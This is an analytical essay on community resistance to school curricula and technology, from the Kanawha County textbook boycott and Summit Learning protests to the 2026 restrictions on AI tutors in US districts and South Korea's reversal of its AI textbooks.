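The content of the books cannot fully explain the dispute. On 12 November, the boycott had nearly emptied the schools of the upper valley, but attendance was close to normal in Charleston and several nearby towns, where the same board had chosen the same books. Some schools also closed in neighbouring Boone and Fayette counties, which did not have the disputed books. The protesters wanted all 325 titles removed, including a handwriting programme that the county had used for more than 25 years and literature books that the schools had used for five years without complaint.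 A year later, most of the books were back and the county was quiet.

Other districts had smaller disputes over similar books. School officials and parents in Washington County, Virginia, soon compromised on one series, while the board in Butler, Pennsylvania, voted to destroy its copies of a short-story anthology. Candor attributes the length of Kanawha's dispute to the law that kept Anson in his seat, the miners, weak policing, outside groups and the media. She quotes the journalist Calvin Trillin, who thought the boycott might have ended within two weeks if a few women had not taken their placards to the coal mines. The miners also had their own reasons to stop work, because their contract expired in November and a strike would reduce the companies' coal stocks.

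Candor was the school system's research director, and blaming outsiders would have suited her employer. But she also says the district should have taken the sex education fight and Stump's election as warnings, and that it did almost nothing to explain the books during the summer. The role of outsiders is also easy to exaggerate. The historian Carol Mason, in *From Textbooks to Tea*, traces close ties between the protesters and national conservative organisations, one of which flew Moore to Oklahoma to speak and raised money from the visit. Mason still regards Moore as self-motivated, which fits the record of 1969 and 1970.

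It is also unclear how many residents agreed with the protesters. A business group that opposed the books endorsed twelve local candidates in the general election on 5 November. A researcher at a regional education laboratory found that endorsed candidates tended to get fewer votes than the others (a correlation of −0.48). Democrats won all 21 offices that day, so the pattern may reflect party more than views on the textbooks, and the researcher noted that the group might have backed weak candidates. Still, a board that judged public opinion by the size of the crowds could have been badly wrong.

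### Summit Learning, 2017 to 2019

Summit Public Schools, a California group of charter schools (publicly funded schools run independently of the local district), offered other schools its teaching program, in which pupils followed an online curriculum largely at their own pace. Five Facebook engineers began working on the software in 2014, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. From 2016, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, committed just under $100 million.

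In an early revolt in 2017, parents in Cheshire, Connecticut, petitioned against the program, and the district dropped it the same year. *The Best Gift for Children* (Bailey, 2017) reports that one mother there said her eleven-year-old son wanted more attention from his teachers. Bailey, a critic of computer-based schooling, was celebrating the result, so her account leaves out any parents who liked the program.

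The Kansas revolt was larger. In 2015 the state promised to support educational "moon shots", and in 2017 it chose McPherson and Wellington, towns of about 13,000 and 8,000 people, to try them. Their schools introduced Summit in 2018. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley Came to Kansas Schools. That Started a Rebellion* (2019), children came home with headaches and cramped hands, and some said they felt more anxious. One child began having seizures again. Another wanted to wear her father's hunting earmuffs in class because pupils now did most of their work alone. A father who visited a fourth-grade class in McPherson said the children "all looked like zombies" and took his ten-year-old out of the school.

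Parents organised in living rooms and churches and went to board meetings in large numbers. In January 2019 pupils at McPherson's middle school walked out of class chanting "No Summit", as *Kansas Students Walk Out to Protest Tech-Based Summit Learning Program* (Ravitch, 2019) describes from local press reports. The district then surveyed the school's parents. The New York Times reported that 77% of those who answered would prefer their child not to be in a Summit classroom, and more than 80% said their child had expressed concerns. Angry parents may have been more likely to reply, but a majority that large is still hard for a school to ignore.

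These complaints were mostly about health, loneliness and time with teachers, and hardly resembled Moore's, but they still involved values. McPherson's superintendent defended the program by saying that pupils were "becoming self-directed learners", which assumes that self-direction is good for a ten-year-old to practise for much of the day. Many parents thought children that age need an adult to teach them.

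Neither side had good evidence about learning. Summit told schools that 98% of its pupils were accepted to four-year colleges and that its graduates finished college at twice the national average rate. The Washington Post's *New concerns about a well-known digital learning platform* describes these figures as central to Summit's marketing. They came from Summit's own charter schools, where families had chosen to enrol and the software was only one part of the teaching, so they could not show how the program would work in a Kansas middle school. No controlled trial had tested it in ordinary districts.

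The districts responded differently. McPherson's superintendent said in April 2019 that change rarely comes "without some bumps in the road", and Wellington's high school principal said most parents there were happy. In Indiana, Pennsylvania, a university survey found that 70% of pupils wanted Summit dropped or made optional. The school board cut the program back, then voted to end it. High school students in Brooklyn walked out over Summit in November 2018.

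By 2019 about 380 schools with 74,000 pupils used Summit, up from about 140 schools two years earlier, and only a handful of communities made national news. Most schools used the same software, backed by the same billionaire, without a public revolt, though some may have had unusually willing parents. Of the earlier 140 or so schools, 48 were charter schools, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Parents rebel against Summit/Facebook/Chan-Zuckerberg online learning platform*, and a family that dislikes a charter school can usually go back to its district school.

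Schools without public protests were not always satisfied, however. Summit said about 10% of schools left the program each year, and Ravitch summarises a Chalkbeat report that the company had understated the figure. At 380 schools, even 10% would mean 38 departures a year. A count of walkouts and petitions would miss nearly all of these departures, including any that followed private complaints from parents.

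### Which districts see conflict

Two case histories cannot show how common such fights are or where to expect them. Several research teams have studied both questions using the conflicts over race, gender and library books that spread through American schools from 2020.

Pollock, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Campaign*, searched news archives for articles about public schools that mentioned "critical race theory", an academic approach to racism whose name campaigners applied to much ordinary teaching about race. They found 10,024 articles from September 2020 to August 2021, which named 1,014 districts. They counted 894 of these districts as affected because the articles showed signs of a campaign, such as the words "petition", "recall" or "censor", or of an angry board meeting. The affected districts made up about 7% of American districts but taught 35% of the pupils.

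Of the affected districts, 41.5% were suburban, compared with 23% of all districts. Affected districts were also more common in politically mixed areas. About 55% were in congressional districts that had split fairly evenly, or leaned only moderately to one side, in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 42% of all congressional districts. The strongest predictor was demographic change. Districts where the white share of enrolment had fallen fastest since 2000 were more than three times as likely to be affected as those where it had barely changed. Whether a state had tried to restrict such teaching made no apparent difference.

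Counts based on news reports favour places with newspapers, and Pollock and colleagues call their total a lower limit, especially for small districts. A congressional district holds roughly three-quarters of a million people, so it can be evenly split politically while the school districts inside it are lopsided. The study's main weakness is that it looked at one characteristic at a time. Large suburban districts tend to have changing populations, mixed politics and local reporters together, so the study cannot show which of these matters.

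Arnold Lyon, Snaider and colleagues (2026), in *Racial Status Threat and Anti-DEI Efforts in Local School Districts*, handled this problem better. They covered 12,897 districts from 2021 to 2023, using several organisations' lists of disputed elections, book challenges and bans. They compared districts within the same state, controlling for size, income, education, poverty and votes for Donald Trump. School board elections were fought over race, gender or sexuality in 1,718 districts (13%), and 714 (6%) faced requests to remove books. In all, 16% of districts had at least one of the two. Only 348 (3%) restricted teaching about race or banned a book.

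Arnold Lyon and colleagues found that demographic change no longer predicted which districts would have a fight once they accounted for other differences between districts, mainly size. Demographic change in the surrounding county did predict which districts would adopt restrictions, as did local Black Lives Matter protests. In a large district, the estimated chance of a book ban was 3.1% where the share of residents of colour had grown by a typical amount and 0.6% where it had not grown. In small districts the link weakened or reversed, perhaps because people there know their neighbours and schools. The study cannot prove causes and relies partly on news reports, but it suggests that fights can start almost anywhere, while local conditions affect whether a board adopts restrictions.

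In 2022, a team including John Rogers, a co-author of *The Conflict Campaign*, surveyed 682 high school principals. More than two-thirds reported substantial conflict over issues such as race or LGBTQ rights, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Political rancor has had chilling effect on public education, survey finds* (2022). LAist reported that 69% of principals in the same survey had seen demeaning or hateful political clashes between pupils, and that the figure was above 80% in evenly divided congressional districts. Rogers told NEA EdJustice that these districts were also far more likely than strongly liberal or conservative ones to have conflict in the wider community.

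Rogers, White and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Conflict*, asked almost every US school superintendent how often their district had faced challenges over race, LGBTQ pupils or library books, and whether these had involved threats or false claims. They combined the answers into a score and rated conflict as moderate in 38% of districts and high in 28% in 2023–24. They estimated that a high-conflict district with 10,000 pupils spent about $812,000 a year on security, lawyers, staff time and replacing employees who left, compared with $250,000 in a low-conflict one.

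Only 467 of about 12,500 superintendents answered, or fewer than 4%. They resembled the whole country in the usual characteristics, but those with a fight to describe may still have been more likely to reply. The dollar figures are also based on the superintendents' own estimates. The true share of districts with serious conflict is probably between the 16% from the lists and the 66% from this survey. In interviews, superintendents said that a few activists, or one or two new board members, could bring conflict to a calm district. Moore's election had much the same effect in Kanawha County.

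### Candidate predictors

Eight features of these disputes might help predict where the next one will start. They are listed roughly from most to least evidence.

- Local political division has the best support. The news study and the principals' survey both found more conflict in evenly divided areas. But Rogers worked on both, and both used congressional districts to measure division. They also covered only arguments about matters such as race and sexuality, so they may not apply to software like Summit.

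- Earlier conflict has moderate support. Kanawha's sex education fight gave the textbook protesters a leader with a seat on the board. Among the districts that adopted restrictions in 2021–23, 77% had also had a disputed election or a book challenge, compared with 15% of other districts. Much of this may be a single dispute at two stages, and nothing comparable is known about the Summit towns.

- Organised networks clearly help a fight to grow and last. The Gablers supplied Moore with objections, and the miners' strikes made the boycott national news. The evidence that networks start fights is weaker, because they may go where people are already angry. Pollock and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two explanations.

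- Topics of religion, sex or nation set off the trouble in Kanawha County, and Moore made them the centre of her campaign. The national studies cannot show how much more dangerous these topics are than others, because they counted only conflicts about race, gender and sexuality. Summit shows that parents will also fight over screens and teaching methods.

- Late discovery by parents has support only from case studies. Few Kanawha residents looked at the books during the month on display, and many first met them through misleading fliers. Candor thinks that earlier explanation would have reduced the damage. But parents in quiet districts often know just as little, so lateness matters only if somebody eventually looks.

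- The lack of a way out has weak support as a cause. Many early Summit schools were charter schools that families could leave, which may help to explain the calm there. Offering a way out after a fight has begun seems to do much less, since Kanawha's boycott continued after the board had promised that no child would have to read an objectionable book.

- Young children may make parents quicker to object, but the evidence is thin. *Communicating*, the elementary series, met the most resistance in Kanawha County, and New York's Rainbow Curriculum, which caused an uproar in the early 1990s over its mentions of gay families, was a guide for first-grade teachers. On the other hand, the other Kanawha books that went to the library were for senior high school, and Brooklyn's high school students walked out over Summit without waiting for their parents.

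- Outside authorship is the weakest predictor. Critics of *Man: A Course of Study*, a social studies course of the 1970s, objected partly because federal money had paid for it, and Zuckerberg's name was a gift to opponents of Summit. But nearly all textbooks and teaching software come from outside the district, including those that nobody minds. All 380 Summit schools had the same author, so authorship cannot explain why McPherson revolted and most of the others did not.

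## Is today's resistance to AI tutors about values?

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI within days of each other, after months of protest by parents. Most protesters objected to children learning from a chatbot at all, or to how schools and companies had introduced one. Few complained about what AI tutors say on religion, sex, race or politics. The more common objections also involve values, because they rest on ideas about good teaching and a good childhood, but a school board cannot answer them by removing offensive content.

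### The bans and protests of 2026

New York City's schools had banned generative AI once before, under Mayor Eric Adams, and then allowed it. In March 2026 Kamar Samuels, the chancellor who runs the schools for Mayor Zohran Mamdani, issued "traffic light" guidance. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that staff could plan lessons with AI but not use it to decide grades, discipline or special education plans. Pupils' own use got a yellow light, meaning teachers should be cautious, which critics found vague. Thousands of parents signed a petition for a moratorium. According to News & Letters' *Backlash growing against tech in education*, an account that favours the protesters, more than 100 people testified at a seven-hour meeting of the city's education panel in the spring, and most opposed AI in schools.

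Before the summer break, Samuels promised to rethink the policy and told principals to stop buying software in the meantime. The new rules came out on 2 September, eight days before classes began. They pause generative AI use for one year for pupils from preschool through eighth grade, about 600,000 children or two-thirds of the city's pupils. High school students may use it in limited ways, such as in lessons about AI. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were switching off AI features in 38 programs they did not name, and that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using.

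Los Angeles went further the same week. Its moratorium covers AI on school devices in every grade for the 2026–27 school year, while a committee works on a longer-term policy. The district had already banned screens in April for pupils below second grade, according to NEPC (2026), an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. In Chicago, school board candidates were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, though the pledge does not bind the schools.

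Parents in Bend, Oregon, protested against Raina, a rainbow-haired chatbot that the school district had given pupils and that its maker, MagicSchool, had promoted as a "new best friend". Baires (2026), in *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot*, reports that parents gathered over a thousand signatures in about three weeks and packed a board meeting on 10 February. MagicSchool had already withdrawn Raina from pupils on 28 January because it shared the parents' worry about unhealthy attachment. The company had announced the change in a newsletter, but the district's technology director was still defending the chatbot to reporters two weeks later. Pupils can now use only a version with a neutral, robotic voice.

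The school board in Salamanca, a small district in western New York, approved a humanoid robot called Sally for nearly $60,000. The district wanted it to help high school students studying robotics. Teachers, residents and state officials objected, and the district put the plan on hold, according to Education Week. The state's education commissioner pointed out that the district had assured her the robot would not teach, although a presentation to its own board had called it a "tutoring platform".

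Parents do not always win. In June the school board in Haverford, Pennsylvania, voted five to three to buy School AI, which includes AI tutors, and Brisk, which drafts feedback for teachers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Haverford parents are worried about chatbots in classrooms* describes parents who felt caught off guard, although the district had consulted teachers. Administrators said they would rather have pupils use one approved platform than move among several, and that teachers were already using free versions of such tools.

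### What people object to

The most common complaint is that AI lets children avoid the work of learning. One Haverford mother said she was "pretty disgusted" by putting chatbots on pupils' computers, and her older child had seen classmates run mathematics questions through AI on their phones. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* cites an experiment in which pupils who had used AI to solve mathematics problems did worse once they lost it. Bastani and colleagues found that a tutoring version of GPT-4 avoided this harm, so the evidence counts more against general chatbots than against tutors that withhold answers, but few parents have reason to know which kind their child's school has bought.

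Resistance to AI tutors is closely related to complaints about screens, which resemble those about Summit Learning. The Bend parents' letter was about iPads and educational apps as well as AI, and the New York rules also restrict laptops for younger pupils. Klein (2026) reports in *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* that campaigners regard AI bans as a good step but also want limits on screen time and on platforms such as YouTube.

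Safety worries centre on children becoming attached to a machine. Natalie Houston, a counsellor who helped lead the Bend protest, said children tend to believe in things that aren't real, especially humanlike ones. Another parent, quoted by Axios, was appalled that a five-year-old who still believed in the Tooth Fairy had to talk to chatbots. MagicSchool called the Bend parents' concerns "valid", which is unusual for a vendor in such a dispute.

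Parents in Salamanca asked what would happen to pupils' personal information. The district replied that Sally would not record pupils or send data to its maker. Parents have some reason to doubt such assurances in general. Scientific American describes a Utah investigation of educational software covered by privacy agreements. It found that 61% of the software shared pupils' data with third parties and 36% shared data with advertisers.

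Teachers fear being replaced, and some parents share that fear. Melinda Person, president of the union New York State United Teachers, said pupils need "real relationships with caring adults", and a recent Salamanca graduate wanted the district to hire more people instead of a robot. John Flagler, a Haverford board member and English teacher, objected to the idea that grading is menial, saying that teachers get to know their students by grading their essays.

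Others distrust the companies. Critics in Bend said the district's policy lets technology firms decide what is safe for children. *The Big Tech Backlash*, in the newsletter Education Wars, argues that parents and teachers are reacting to "big tech domination more generally" as well as to screens and the arrival of Khanmigo.

Objections to the moral or political content of an AI tutor's answers are rare. The press accounts of Bend, Salamanca and Haverford, together with Axios's national one, name 13 people who objected or raised doubts, none of whom complained of a political or religious slant. Chris Shelton, a Haverford board member, came closest by asking about chatbots that play historical figures. School AI had acknowledged the year before that its Anne Frank character left out critical details about the Nazis' role in the Holocaust. Person, the union president, raised a different moral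 objection, saying that a robot from a company associated with sex dolls had no place in a classroom. The robot's maker has a sister company with a stake in a sex-doll manufacturer, and says the two businesses are separate.

Even if both count, that makes two people out of 13. Reporters choose whom to quote, and the hundred or more New Yorkers who testified in the spring may have raised subjects that nobody wrote down. But local reporters usually cover disputes about politics in the classroom, so frequent complaints of that kind would probably have appeared somewhere.

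These complaints are rare, but that does not prove that parents would be happy with a tutor's answers. Kanawha's protesters could photocopy a passage and hand it out, but parents usually don't see what an AI tutor writes to other people's children. Schools have also bought these tools mainly for mathematics, writing and homework help, where a slanted answer is harder to notice. The Anne Frank complaint was about a history tool that anyone could try and whose answers anyone could share.

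### What the campaign groups want

Even Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group known for challenging books and lessons about race and gender, does not mention political bias in the five principles it announced on AI. The group signed the White House's pledge to support AI education and published model laws and school board policies. It wants parents to have "transparency, consent, and real control", and it says that AI must never replace teachers in core instruction or grading. One of its principles rules out AI for social-emotional learning, meaning lessons on handling feelings and relationships. Many conservatives oppose those lessons because they think families should teach such things, so this demand is partly about values.

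Teachers' unions oppose some uses of AI and help with others. While Person's union was fighting the Salamanca robot, the American Federation of Teachers was working with AI developers to train 400,000 teachers, as Education Week has reported. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to privacy and safety protections that a teachers' union had demanded for the Claude for Teachers product. The unions appear to want a say over the tools and secure jobs for their members, and neither aim requires a ban.

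Parent groups disagree about bans, but the split does not follow party lines. The National Parents Union, a network of more than 1,800 parent organisations, argues against them in *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026). Its co-founder, Keri Rodrigues, told Rubin, in *Survey*, that regulating AI "requires a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and that children should learn what AI is before they use it in class. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, supports pausing AI in schools, which puts it on the same side as New York's left-wing mayor. Progressive organisations such as the Century Foundation are also hostile to the industry.

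Those who want AI in class mostly argue that a ban would hurt the children with the fewest alternatives. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that AI benefits pupils with special needs and those learning English. Salamanca's superintendent said his students usually have to travel one to two hours to see new technology, and hoped the robot would make up for some of that. In Haverford, board member LaTonia Lee thought pupils would fall behind if the district ignored a technology that she said "is not going anywhere".

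### Why the polls disagree

Polls on AI in schools conflict, so campaigners on every side can cite one. Three surveys by Echelon Insights for the National Parents Union give a mixed picture: the union's *February 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), its *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) and the September survey reported in *Protect and Prepare*. Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026) reports monthly polls by Morning Consult that look favourable to AI, as does *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* from My School Choice, a site that promotes school choice. A July YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies looks unfavourable. The institute previewed it in September in *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), and Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) reported more of its results in November.

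| Source | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union, February 2026 | 1,511 public school parents | Benefits and downsides of AI in public education | 20% said benefits outweigh downsides, 18% the reverse, 52% about equal |
| Beecher Local, March to May 2026 | About 1,300 school parents a month | Support for AI in classrooms | 60% in favour |
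| National Parents Union, May–June 2026 | 1,527 public school parents | Whether the child's school should focus on teaching effective use of AI | 63% important, 12% not at all |
| Institute for Family Studies, July 2026 | 2,000 parents of school-age children | A policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" | 75% in favour, 25% against |
| Terry, same July survey | The same 2,000 parents | Pupils' use of AI in schools | 56% wanted it fully blocked, about a quarter wanted less of it |
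| National Parents Union, September 2026 | 1,528 public school parents | Banning pupils' use of AI chatbots during the school day | 71% in favour |
| National Parents Union, September 2026 | The same 1,528 parents | Teaching pupils to use AI tools effectively | 77% in favour |
| My School Choice, undated | 2,053 parents | How far schools should use AI | 47% actively integrate it, 30% limited or moderate use, 19% little or none |

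The questions are about different things, since "AI in schools" can mean a chatbot for a seven-year-old, a lesson on spotting faked photographs, or a teacher drafting a quiz at home. A parent can reasonably want the lesson and the quiz but not the chatbot. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) found that voters' support for AI in schools ranged from 12% to 63% depending on the use named in the question.

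This explains the oddest pair of numbers in the table. In the September survey, 71% of parents backed a ban on chatbots and 77% wanted schools to teach children to use AI well. At least 48% of parents must therefore hold both views (71 + 77 − 100), so at least two-thirds of those who support the ban also want the teaching. They may have in mind a teacher showing a class how AI works, or they may tend to agree with whatever sounds responsible.

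Poll results also depend on the answers offered. The February survey let parents say that benefits and downsides were about equal, and half of them did. The July survey's 75% to 25% split leaves nobody undecided, and "pause" is a mild word for a policy that would remove tools many schools already use. My School Choice offered "limited or moderate" use, which probably attracted some parents who would otherwise have had to choose between a great deal of AI and almost none. Wording may not explain the whole gap between the 19% who wanted little or no AI in that poll and the 56% who wanted pupils' use blocked in the other.

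The samples also differ, though probably by less. Echelon drew its February respondents from an online marketplace for survey-takers and weighted them to match public school parents nationally. Its published margin of error of 2.6 points assumes random selection, and people who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other parents. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) used a random sample of 720 parents of middle and high school students in December 2025. It too found parents who wanted schools to teach responsible use of AI and also worried about its effect on learning, so that combination is not just a product of online panels.

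Timing may have contributed to the September survey's results. The survey began on 7 September, days after the New York and Los Angeles announcements. The National Parents Union had not asked parents the chatbot question in February or May, so nobody can say how much the news changed their answers.

Each sponsor has also favoured the numbers that suit it. The National Parents Union calls the parents who want bans "a rounding error", but it bases this mainly on answers about screen time, such as the 11% who want screens banned from kindergarten to second grade. Its own survey found 71% in favour of banning chatbots during the school day. The Institute for Family Studies says little about how many parents want their children to learn to use AI. Together, the surveys suggest that most American parents would, for now, keep chatbots away from pupils during lessons, and that most also want schools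 to teach children about AI.

Parents' explanations fit this reading. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes a survey of 2,290 mothers by the research firm Count on Mothers in late 2025. Only 6% had few reservations, while about a third were open to AI in schools with proper oversight. About two-thirds listed unsafe or inappropriate content among their top concerns, just over half worried that children could not tell real from fake, and 47% worried about learning and development. For some mothers, "inappropriate" may include a tutor's views on gender or religion. But the mothers quoted in the report talked about bots that pass for people and companies using children as guinea pigs. Pam Craig, a Massachusetts mother of three teenagers, told Rubin that AI was "a great resource", but she feared that pupils would rely on it and not learn the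 material.

### How the predictors did

Local political division is the best-supported predictor of fights over race and gender, but it did not predict the resistance to AI tutors in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, which all vote heavily Democratic. The National Parents Union found that Republican and Democratic parents were within four points of each other on every technology policy it tested in September. K-12 Dive reported a survey in which 80% of Republican voters and 76% of Democratic voters wanted government to set clear rules for technology in schools instead of leaving it to teachers. Because this opposition has supporters in both parties, it can arise where one party dominates.

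Topic also failed as a predictor, as the rarity of content complaints would suggest. None of the disputes began over religion, sex or nation, though the Salamanca robot became a national story because of its connection to sex dolls.

Late discovery explains the resistance much better. Haverford's parents learned of the contracts shortly before the vote, Bend's technology director did not know what his pupils were using, and New York's officials could not say how much AI was in their schools. In the February survey, 57% of parents said their child's school had not asked parents for their views on AI tools that school year. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm*, which draws on interviews, also describes parents left out of decisions about AI. *AI Readiness in US Schools* (2026), a survey commissioned by IBM, found that 52% of parents got information about AI in education from social media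 and only 20% from their school or district. Most Kanawha families also first heard about the books from someone other than the school. As in the earlier disputes, though, late discovery alone cannot explain why protests broke out in Bend and not elsewhere.

Organised networks are involved in today's resistance, as they were in past disputes, and it is again unclear whether they caused it. Brendan Bouffard, a father in Bend who sat on the district's technology advisory group, is also a lawyer for Fairplay, a national organisation that campaigns on children's online safety. Like Alice Moore, he had both a local grievance and national connections, and it is hard to say which came first.

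The evidence on earlier conflict is mixed. All the disputes with a known history followed quarrels over technology, not the curriculum. New York had already reversed its AI policy once and been subject to a statewide ban on smartphones in schools, and Los Angeles had restricted phones and then screens before it restricted AI. A superintendent looking for warning signs should therefore check for petitions about phones and iPads as well as disputes about library books.

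The students' young age explains some of the resistance. New York's restrictions stopped at the end of eighth grade, and the Tooth Fairy complaint would have been less striking if it had been about a sixteen-year-old. But Los Angeles included high schools in its restrictions, and the Salamanca and Haverford tools were mainly for older students. In the July survey, 72% of parents of high school students supported a pause, close to the 75% of all parents.

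It remains hard to judge whether letting families opt out reduces resistance. The Bend parents wanted more choice over how much their own children used screens but were not offered it, so their case does not show whether it would have calmed them. Outside authorship remains a weak predictor of resistance, but it does give opponents a common target. In the Count on Mothers survey, 19% of the mothers feared that AI companies put profit ahead of children's safety.

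### Whether control stands in for values

Many of these complaints are about control, meaning who chose the tool, who can see what it does and who can refuse it. Some parents might talk about control because it sounds more reasonable than saying they dislike a tutor's politics. In Kanawha County, the people who demanded a say over textbooks had strong views about what was in them.

The party figures are evidence against the suspicion that fear of a biased tutor drives the demand for control. Most tests find that chatbots lean left, so if this fear were the cause, Republican parents should be noticeably keener on restrictions, and they are not. Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies also reports that parents worry more about technology than about failing to pass on their values to their children. Still, conservative parents may distrust the model's politics while progressive parents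 distrust the billionaire who owns it, which could lead both to give pollsters the same answer.

In Bend, MagicSchool removed the character that parents had objected to, which dealt with the worry about attachment, but the parents still wanted limits on iPads and a greater role in choosing software. Their wish for control was evidently sincere and went well beyond one chatbot. In the February survey, 79% of parents wanted to be involved in decisions about AI at their child's school, and 16% preferred to leave those decisions to the school. Parents can want a say in whether their children get an AI tutor even if they have never seen its answers.

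Concern about content may also help explain why 84% of parents in the May survey said the law should require chatbots to let parents limit the topics discussed with their child. The question came alongside others about self-harm and illegal behaviour, so many of those parents were probably thinking of danger. But it named no topics, so a parent who wants to stop a chatbot discussing suicide and one who wants to stop it discussing evolution would both have answered yes.

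## What happened when national governments brought in AI tutors?

An American parent who objects to an AI tutor can usually complain to a local school board. When a national government chooses the software, ministries and parliaments handle the dispute, and political parties soon get involved. In South Korea, a conservative government ordered AI textbooks for every school, and a liberal majority in parliament revoked their legal status as textbooks after one semester. El Salvador and Estonia have also introduced AI tutors nationally, but in different ways.

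### What South Korea planned

South Korea's education ministry announced in January 2023 that schools would get AI digital textbooks in 2025. Commercial publishers made these subscription programs and the state authorised them. The software tracked each pupil's answers, adjusted the pace and difficulty, and reported to the teacher. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* says the textbooks used generative AI to create customised material and offered captions and translations. Many had a chatbot, but much of the content was adaptive exercises, so they were only partly AI tutors.

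The minister, Lee Ju-ho, hoped the textbooks would give every child the personal attention that richer families buy from private cram schools. Schools were to start using them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, in the third and fourth grades of elementary school and the first year of both middle and high school. Other subjects, including history and social studies, would follow by 2028. According to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*, parliament's research service estimated that subscriptions would cost between 1.93 and 6.62 trillion won (about $1.2 billion to $4.3 billion) over four years.

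The state auditor later examined how the ministry had reached its decision. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that officials made it in seven internal meetings. They also held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings in 2023, but did not ask the teachers, pupils and parents who would use the textbooks whether or when to introduce them, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry ran no pilot. It gave publishers the main technical standards only in December 2023, after they had begun development, so they had to redesign their systems.

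Opposition to South Korea's AI textbooks began well before they arrived. In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against them, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The parents said children's constant use of devices was already causing serious problems, and they wanted research on children's whole development as well as their marks. That December, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers surveyed by a teachers' union that opposed the plan said their training had been inadequate. After the regional education chiefs asked the ministry to slow down, it dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science until 2027.

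These complaints, much like those in Kansas and Oregon, were about screens, privacy, cost and preparation, and hardly ever about slanted content. As in American schools, the software came first to subjects where slant is hard to notice, and the publishers had to follow the national curriculum. The history textbooks, which Koreans would have been much more likely to fight over, never reached classrooms.

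### From a mandate to a choice, and then a law

President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December the opposition Democratic Party used its majority to pass a bill limiting the legal definition of a textbook to books and e-books. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed it in January. By then the ministry was already postponing compulsory use and letting schools decide for themselves whether to use AI textbooks in 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Education Postpones Full Introduction of AI Textbooks by One Year*).

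The Sun Malaysia reported that 3,870 of 11,932 schools (32.4%) chose to adopt an AI textbook in at least one subject. The auditors found that in these schools, an average of 8.1% of pupils used a textbook on more than ten days between March and May 2025, and 60% never logged in. If these schools were of average size, under 3% of all pupils in the eligible grades used the textbooks regularly.

The auditors surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at participating schools, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason they gave was that the software was just the paper textbook in digital form. Rest of World spoke to Ko Ho-dam, a high school pupil on the island of Jeju who had been curious about the textbooks but was disappointed by them. Other pupils and teachers complained of technical faults, factual errors and extra work.

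The publishers had a more favourable survey. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reports that more than 75% of the teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, and that worries about literacy and concentration were over twice as common among teachers who did not use them. Teachers who disliked the textbooks would mostly have stopped using them, so the first figure is weak evidence of how useful teachers in general found them. The difference in worries may mean that using the textbooks eased teachers' fears, or that the worried teachers never tried them.

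Yoon's removal led to an election in June 2025, which the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won. On 4 August the party passed its bill again without opposition support. The law excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology" from the definition of a textbook, so AI textbooks became optional teaching materials (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). According to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025), their textbook status had rested on a regulation. Parliament had therefore never voted to make the software a textbook.

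Schools were already free to refuse the textbooks, so the law's immediate effect was financial. Schools would lose the government subsidy, and publishers warned in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* that the annual fee could double to nearly 100,000 won (about $65) per textbook. They expected adoption to fall to 2% or 3%. It fell from 37% to 19% by September, leaving 2,095 schools using the textbooks, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Abandons AI Textbooks After Four-Month Trial*. Some schools had already secured money for the autumn, so that figure may not show how many valued the software enough to pay for it.

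### The aftermath in 2026

The government had spent 1.41 trillion won on preparations by 2025, and publishers say they invested another 800 billion. The publishers filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025, and on 23 June 2026 more than ten of them sued the ministry for about 200 billion won ($129 million). Herald Business reports that they had agreed not to publicise the lawsuit because they still sell to the schools and education offices.

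*AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (Park, 2026), an article in the newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the educational technology industry was still cutting back in late November. Publishers had laid off developers, and two companies had cut research spending by 37% and 66% even though their sales and profits rose that year. The ministry had announced no new plan for educational technology since September 2023.

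The South Korean government still supports AI in education, including through two policies that do not require eight-year-olds to learn from software. The education ministry's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026) announced that working teachers would write textbooks for 16 school subjects about AI, for use from March 2028. The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) reports that university students will get free access to paid AI services from March 2027.

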